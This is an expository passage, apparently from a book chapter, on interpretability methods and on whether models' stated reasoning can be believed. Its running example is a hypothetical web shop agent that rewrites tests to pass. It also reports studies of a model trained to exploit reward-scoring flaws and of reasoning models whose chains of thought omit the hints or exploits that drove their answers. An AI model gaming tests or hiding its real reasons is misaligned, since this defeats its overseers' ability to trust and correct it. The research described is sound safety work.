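If the model has 4,096 activations at that place and the researchers choose an expansion factor of 8, then *z* has 32,768 entries. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from *z*. It gives each entry a fixed direction, multiplies that direction by the entry's value and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

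L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

averaged over the activations from a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of *z* to 0, and the number λ sets how strongly it does so. Counting the nonzero entries would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change when an entry changes slightly, so it gives training no indication of which way to move. Researchers usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could cheat by halving its entries and doubling the directions, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

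The result is a dictionary in which each entry has a direction and a rule for when it is active. The entries have no names, so to label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common.

The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means the autoencoder underestimates how strongly a feature is present. If a single feature is present with strength 1, and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2 rather than at 1. Newer versions avoid this in various ways. A Top-k autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries for each token, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

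By the middle of 2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to recover millions of features from models with billions of parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, many of these features come much closer than neurons to having a single meaning, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. The second finding matters more, because a label that fits the passages that activate a feature most strongly may still describe something the model does not use. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, that activating it alone produces the concept, and that it does not affect other concepts.

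### Where the dictionaries break down

A dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained, and that part can greatly affect the model's performance. Researchers at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. An investigator who studied only the dictionary would miss much of what made GPT-4 better than that weaker model.

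Many dictionary entries are not useful. Barez and colleagues report that dead features, which almost never activate, can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. Other entries duplicate one another. Better training methods reduce both problems.

Feature splitting is harder to fix. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one entry often splits into several narrower ones. This may help, as when an entry for "bank" splits into investment banks and river banks, or it may only produce detectors for particular words. In feature absorption, a specific entry takes over part of a general one. An entry for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because the dictionary has a separate entry for "short". This would be a serious weakness in a safety monitor. A company that watched an entry for "editing a test" could miss the web shop agent's edit if the dictionary also had an entry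 for edits to pricing tests.

The sparsity penalty can cause a dictionary to learn entries that do not correspond to the model's own features. In the two-neuron example, chess and tax together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three true directions can describe this exactly using two entries of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Adding a direction that points at (0.5, 0.87) reduces this to one entry of strength 1 and a penalty of λ. If texts about both chess and tax were common enough, training would favour the extra entry even though the model has no separate feature for the combination.

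Training the same autoencoder twice also gives different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They looked for the best one-to-one pairing between the two dictionaries, and counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same partner. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the dictionaries had about 32,000 entries each and shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries on the small model, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary still appeared in none of the others.

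Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test of how well it predicted where the feature would activate. Its closest match in the second dictionary activated on characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many features that an investigator could understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

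The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent than Top-k ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common, so scale may not resolve the disagreement.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of the disagreement between dictionaries. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained dictionary. The stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As groups, though, the unstable features reflected structure that did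 recur. On this account, different dictionaries often capture the same small group of dimensions but divide it up differently. An investigator should therefore be wary of naming an unstable feature and treating it as a part of the model.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

Linear probes are a simple alternative to sparse autoencoders. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without a concept, record the model's activations on both and fit a single direction that separates them. Barez and colleagues report that probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, and that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform sparse autoencoders at steering a model's behaviour. They also note that autoencoders with better reconstruction do not reliably do better on practical tasks, so improving the training loss may not do much to produce a working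 monitor.

This is a strong argument against using a dictionary to look for something already known. If the web shop agent's developer has a few hundred examples of agents rewriting tests, a probe is the natural first choice. But a probe can find only what someone thought to label. If nobody suspects the cause of the rewrite, a dictionary at least offers candidates. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend sparse autoencoders for exploration, though some older statistical methods have recently matched them at this in small comparisons.

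### Taking apart the parameters instead

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations but not the weights that produce them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits up the weights with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition.

They write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

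Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, *v*, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, *u*, to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

A matrix can be split into subcomponents in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a test for a good split. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then switches off the unimportant ones, fully or partly, and compares the model's predictions with the original ones. It tries random combinations and also uses an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging ones. Training penalises any change in the predictions, having many important subcomponents for a token, and having subcomponents that are important too often.

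The method has to remove the supposedly unimportant subcomponents in different combinations because two of them might cancel each other out. Removing either one would then change the output, but removing both would not, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would miss them. This requirement also prevents the method from creating a separate subcomponent for every input, which would reproduce the model's behaviour like a giant lookup table without explaining it.

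Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of Llama 3 8B. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the method used only 9,972, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many had a recognisable role. One responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". One mechanism, which attended to recent tokens, was spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only parts of it. Removing a single subcomponent greatly weakened this mechanism.

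The method did not show feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable count is the paper's most encouraging result, because it suggests that the number of parts the method finds depends partly on the model. The method also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders when each was trained in its usual way, but it had no clear lead when both were trained on the same objective.

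The decomposition is still far from exact. With random combinations of unimportant subcomponents switched off, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. With stricter ways of removing them, the figure fell as low as 8%. The adversary could do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical. It was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its choice and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are very important. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance is the right goal, since an adversary can also exploit random noise in unused parts of the model, but they have not settled how much resistance is enough.

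They also hand-edited one subcomponent involved in emoticons so that the model would complete them with the letter "o", and it did so more often. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and they describe the hand edit as a cherry-picked example. They say their explanations of the model's behaviour are incomplete, because they can trace how strongly one subcomponent influences another but cannot yet state the rule by which the subcomponents together produce the output.

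### Training models to be sparse

Developers could also try to build models that are easier to interpret. In 2022 Elhage and other researchers tested this with an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax probability within the layer. If three neurons have the values 4, 2 and 0, SoLU changes them to about 3.47, 0.23 and 0. The second neuron falls from half the value of the first to about 7% of it, so weak neurons become much weaker relative to strong ones. More neurons acquired a single meaning. But superposition remained in a less visible form, because weak neurons still carried many overlapping features at low values, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify them again.

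Gao and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, applied the constraint to the weights. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to 0. They gradually tightened this limit until less than 1% of the weights remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then received input from far fewer others, and the circuits behind particular behaviours became much smaller. Removing parts of the network confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the behaviours.

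Sparser models performed worse on their tasks. Making them larger recovered some of the loss, and a large sparse model could match a smaller one's performance with simpler circuits. But training took much more computation than usual, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Commercial models have many thousands of times as many. A company would also have to train a new model to use the method.

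Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than training a new one. Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model so that each attention head reads from only a few tokens, and its performance stayed close to the original's. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model together with a sparse autoencoder while forcing the dictionary's directions to be at right angles to each other. Each set of activations then has only one possible description, which directly addresses the problem of different dictionaries describing the same activations differently. But fine-tuning also changes the model, so the resulting dictionary describes the fine-tuned version and may not explain the original.

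## Tracing the computation behind a single output

A list of the features active in a model does not explain its output, because it leaves out how the features affect one another. To learn this, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the model's computation that they claim produces a particular behaviour. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the circuit behind a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

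### Building a replacement model

The method starts with a copy of the model made from parts that are easier to interpret. A transformer's attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each position in the text separately. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention layers and replace the MLPs with a transcoder, which predicts their outputs from their inputs.

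Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer *m* is

ŷₘ = D₁ₘa₁ + D₂ₘa₂ + … + Dₘₘaₘ,

where aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, and Dₖₘ contains the directions that those features add at layer *m*. Training reduces the prediction error in all layers together with a sparsity penalty.

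The largest transcoder for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features. The replacement model built from it chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

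The copy disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for an explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt and add error terms for the difference between each MLP's real output and the copy's prediction of it. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

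### From an attribution graph to a test

The effects of a model's parts normally cannot be added up, because attention and other nonlinear steps make them interact. The local replacement model avoids this by fixing the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale activations, at their values for one prompt. The input to a feature *t* is then a plain sum:

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ.

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature *s*, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to *t* on this prompt. When three earlier features contribute 3, 2 and −1, the input to *t* is 4, and *t* becomes active if its threshold is below 4. A different prompt has different attention patterns, so it needs a new graph.

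An attribution graph shows all these contributions as arrows running from the prompt tokens, through the active features, to the possible output tokens. The error terms also appear, with arrows leading out but none leading in, because nobody knows what produced them.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rescale the arrows into each node to add up to 1 and put their strengths in a matrix *A*. The entries of *A*² give the total strength of all two-step paths between nodes, the entries of *A*³ give that of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum of these matrices gives each node's total influence on the output, and the software removes the nodes with little influence. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that it accounted for all the inputs to the important nodes. The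 default setting produced a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the result with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a remembered association alongside the two-step route.

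This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to test it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a remembered association between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced Sacramento.

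The same approach revealed some planning. When the model was asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line. Lindsey and colleagues then activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

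### How the model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Their graph of the computation has two main paths. In the path for approximate size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

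Between the digits and the sum, the graph contains what they call lookup table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model needs an intermediate step like this because no single feature can detect a sum directly from separate features for the two numbers. The input to such a feature would have the form g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c, and therefore

g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4).

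If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, and the threshold is 0, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Lookup features solve this problem because each one detects particular combinations of digits. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then combine the results for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on.

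Interventions supported the two paths. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and suppressing the approximate features did the reverse. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model confidently answer 98, as if it had used 9 + 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features made it answer 91, although using 6 + 6 for the last digit would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

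Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active outside ordinary sums, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year, so predicting the date requires adding the same final digits, 6 and 9. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They had worked out the feature's role from a different kind of prompt, so this result is good evidence that they identified it correctly.

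Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph contains no carrying step. The researchers traced the answer again in the longer conversation and found the same features, so the different prompt does not explain the mismatch. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process during training.

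The model's explanation is plausible but appears unfaithful. The interventions show that the approximate and last-digit paths affect the answer, but the explanation leaves out both the approximation and the way the two results combine. The graph is incomplete, however, so an error term could hide a carrying step.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement, not a score on a fixed test. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

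The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two measures put every pair in the same order. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their tests of individual explanations are less precise than the graphs, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

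Many of the gaps in the graphs concern attention. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by looking for an earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model looked there, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

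Tracing works on one token at a time, so an investigator in the web shop case would have to pick one, such as the token where the agent began to write the wrong total into the test. The graph might show that the total came from the documentation page, but it would not show why the model used that page instead of the rule in the pricing file, which is what the programmer wants to know.

Error terms can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Another problem is that the graph shows only active features, when the explanation may depend on why a feature was inactive. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer, which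 are active by default and which familiar names suppress. To explain why it invented an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. The researchers could find them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the made-up "Michael Batkin", but that requires knowing what to compare.

Despite these gaps, the method can reveal things a developer would want to know. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these flaws was active on all 100 short prompts when they were written as requests to an assistant, but on only one of them without that format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about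 48% to 12%. The web shop agent's developer might run a similar check for a general tendency to pass tests by any means. In this experiment, though, the researchers already knew which goal to look for.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its tracing software for models with public parameters. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the software's graphs partially reveal a model's steps. Anyone with such a model can now repeat this kind of analysis, but customers of a closed model still depend on its provider for it.

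### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. The network from earlier that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1 works by detecting "at least one" and subtracting "both". Another network can do the same job by detecting "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*". A third can combine them:

y = ½[ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)] + ½[ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)].

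If we count any output above 0.25 as a yes, each half of this network gives the right answer for every input when it runs alone. An investigator who found only the first half would conclude that the network computes "at least one, but not both", while one who found only the second half would describe a different calculation. Neither description would cover the whole network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for such alternatives in a network they had trained on this task. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every test input. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations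 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron can have several interpretations because its activations can be divided into "true" and "false" in more than one way. The unit ReLU(a + b), for example, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if 1 counts as true and AND if 1 counts as false. The rest of the network rules out some of these choices, but hundreds remained in this experiment.

Méloux and colleagues then tried the reverse approach, which starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. These matches had passed interventions on the network's internal activations, so the ambiguity does not arise only because the first test looked at outputs alone.

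As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count excluded the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. The number of interpretations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to four. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks did. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That task is still simple, and nobody can count the circuits in a language model this way. But researchers who present a single circuit for a language model can't assume that it is the only one that would have passed their tests.

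### When any algorithm fits any network

To look for an algorithm inside a network, researchers need a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs that task.

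They test mappings with interchange interventions. Take the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate value, which records whether the person giving was named first or second. If that value is replaced with the one from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi". The researchers make the corresponding swap in the network, using the mapping to decide what to replace. The mapping's score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

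Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect mapping exists under five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep different inputs distinguishable and be able to lead to any possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. The mapping exists because, if the activations still contain everything about the input, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer, which means the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

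Their experiments, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, went further than the proof. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues check explanation methods by replacing a model's weights with random numbers, and unrestricted mappings clearly fail this check.

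Allowing only linear mappings, which treat intermediate values as directions in the activations, avoids the problem. For the largest model, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. A high score for a linear mapping is therefore much more informative. But models may store some features nonlinearly, which a linear mapping would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

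The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, however, the mappings did work on held-out test examples.

Attribution graphs are less exposed to this result because each of their features adds fixed directions to the model's activations. But the transcoder is also a trained network, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may reproduce the original model's activations by different means. They give a possible example from a prompt about Copenhagen. When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder skipped these steps, which made the graph simpler but perhaps less faithful.

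### The difficulty of finding the best circuit

If many circuits fit, an obvious rule is to prefer the smallest, but a large model has too many subsets of components to check them all. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked in 2024 whether a better search could avoid this, and found that many questions about circuits are computationally hard. The time needed to answer them can grow so fast with the size of the network that larger computers hardly help, and computer scientists do not expect anyone to find a method that is fast for every network.

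A hardness result concerns the worst case, and the worst networks may be unlike any that training produces. Planning the shortest delivery route through a list of addresses is also hard in this sense, yet software often finds the best route through thousands of them. The result therefore does not show whether the circuits in a particular language model are hard to find. However, a researcher who has found a small circuit will usually be unable to prove that no smaller one exists.

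Less demanding questions can be much easier to answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" and illustrates them with a toy network that has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and six components. The first component computes *y*, the second and third both compute *x*, the fourth and fifth both compute whether exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1, and the sixth is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals *y*.

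| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Component 1 |

In the second row, components 2 and 3 only cancel each other, but an investigator who removed one component at a time would wrongly conclude that both are essential.

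Adolfi and colleagues introduced a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit. The number of checks it needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the network, so a network with 1,000 components needs about ten. For a network of the same size, Hadad and colleagues' method for finding locally minimal circuits may need on the order of a million. Each check can take a lot of computation, depending on what the researcher wants to prove about the circuit.

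### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it might fail on an input just outside the sample. Hadad and colleagues use verification software, which can prove that a statement about a network holds for a whole continuous range of inputs. They require a circuit *C* to stay close to the full model *G* for every input *z* within a distance ε of a chosen example *x*:

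‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

Researchers can check a circuit against the model by joining the two into one larger network with a shared input. Software then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

When researchers test a circuit, they have to give the components outside it some values, such as zeros or averages, and the circuit may work only with those values. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to work with every combination of values those components could take for inputs in a given range. In tests on image-recognition models, their circuits held up much better than circuits found by sampling, which even tiny changes could break.

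These guarantees rule out explanations that succeed only because the researcher chose convenient test cases. Extending them to language models would be difficult. Hadad and colleagues used standard vision models from research on verification, and small changes to the input are easier to define for images, where every pixel can become slightly brighter, than for text, which is made of discrete words.

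The guarantees also do not make an explanation unique. In the toy network, component 1 alone and the pair of components 2 and 4 both reproduce the model exactly, and both are subset-minimal. They share no components, and one copies *y* while the other combines two values that depend on *x*. Choosing the smaller circuit leaves one explanation here, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that size is a good general rule, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it used one extra node. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

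They consider it more promising to require an explanation to account for what it leaves out. In the network with two halves, removing the first half changes none of the answers, because the second half still works. Anyone who claimed the first half was the whole explanation would have to explain this, and looking for the reason would lead them to the second half.

### What counts as success

Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they want different things from interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues say their goal is to reverse-engineer how models work on the inside. On this view, a model has parts, roles and connections to be discovered, and an incomplete account is a step towards a better one. The main argument for this goal is safety, because a partial explanation could leave out the mechanism that causes harm in a situation nobody has tested. The main argument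 against it is that researchers have so far produced useful graphs for only about a quarter of prompts to a small model, and each graph covers only part of the computation behind one token.

A more practical view is that an explanation only needs to help people predict or control what a model does. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and cite a dispute over the method that Sutter and colleagues later tested. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and others replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Both sides could be right, because an explanation can be useful for control without describing what the model normally does.

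For the web shop agent, the practical view would often be enough. If suppressing a group of features stops the agent from rewriting tests and does not make it worse at fixing bugs, the developer can use that result even if other circuits would explain the behaviour equally well. But if she wants to know whether the agent might cheat in another way, such as by deleting a log, the choice of explanation matters, because two circuits that fit every case she has tested may lead her to expect different behaviour in a new one.

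Méloux and colleagues also suggest that several explanations may be acceptable, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same motion in different terms. The comparison is limited because physicists can translate between the two formulations and know that they give the same predictions. Nobody has shown this for the thousands of interpretations of the small logic network, some of which place the same step in different neurons.

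A more sceptical view is that internal structure may never yield explanations people can use. Havlík, for example, claims that large-scale abilities cannot be derived from the activity of neurons. The Anthropic work provides some support for a weaker version of this view. Ameisen and colleagues say that even pruned graphs take considerable time and effort to understand. They also made numerous mistakes when they labelled the addition features from text examples alone, such as taking the feature for 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. They were able to correct these mistakes by checking every sum of two numbers below 100, but no complete list exists of the situations in which an agent might rewrite a test.

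The addition example is also the best reply to the sceptics. "It estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit separately" is a short, easy-to-follow explanation, and it correctly predicts which parts of the computation an intervention will disturb. But people wrote that sentence by simplifying a graph that was already a simplification of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues call such summaries "subjectively determined". A user can easily understand such a summary but would need access to the model's activations to check it.

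## Whether a model's stated reasoning can be believed

Most current language models write out some reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and reading it doesn't require access to the model's activations. If the web shop agent's chain of thought contained the sentence "The real fix is hard, so I'll change the test", the programmer would seem to have her answer without any circuit tracing. Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations of this kind. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the preceding year that used chains of thought, 244 also described them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

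### Working that the model needs

A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot reach the answer otherwise. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A model with 80 layers can therefore carry out at most 80 layers of computation in a row. Any longer calculation must pass through written tokens, which go back in at the first layer.

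Suppose an agent calculates the total price of three items at 20 euros each, with a 15% discount and 20% tax. It writes 60, then 51, then 61.20. If the model can't do all three steps before it writes anything, the written 51 is part of the computation. An investigator can check this by changing the 51 to 41 and letting the model continue. If the total comes out as 49.20, the model used the written number.

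A model may not need to write "I'm changing the test because the documentation gives the higher total" in order to make the change. If it would have made the same edit without writing the sentence, the sentence is only an account for the reader. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Such an account can be true, but the edit would be the same if it were false. An error in reasoning that the model needs to write out, by contrast, tends to make the answer wrong. A developer could also train the model to stop writing such accounts without making it any worse at its job.

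Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text can be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues warn that it might contain only harmless steps while other reasoning stays in the activations. The words also may not have their usual meaning, although models tend to use ordinary language because they were trained on so much of it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes to see whether Claude models' answers changed. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

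### Planting the real reason

A model's stated reason is hard to check when nobody knows the real one. Researchers therefore put the real reason in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the final answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

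Developers then began to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Training usually rewards these models only for their answers, so it does less to make the chains look good. Korbak and colleagues think this makes the chains more trustworthy than reasoning that an ordinary model writes when prompted. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

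The experiment used multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA. The model answered each question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a different option. One hint gave the user's opinion, another contained what looked like the grading program's code, and a third marked the "right" option with a black square, as in ten earlier examples. If the model switched to the hinted option, another language model judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint and relied on it.

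Chen and colleagues corrected for answers that change by chance. Suppose 30 answers out of 100 change to the hinted option and 6 change to the two remaining options combined. If chance changes are equally likely to land on each option, about 3 of the 30 would have happened anyway, and the other 27 are attributed to the hint.

When the hint had changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The chains that left it out were longer on average than those that included it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward. These models' chains of thought included the exploit less than 2% of the time.

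### Replications in 2026

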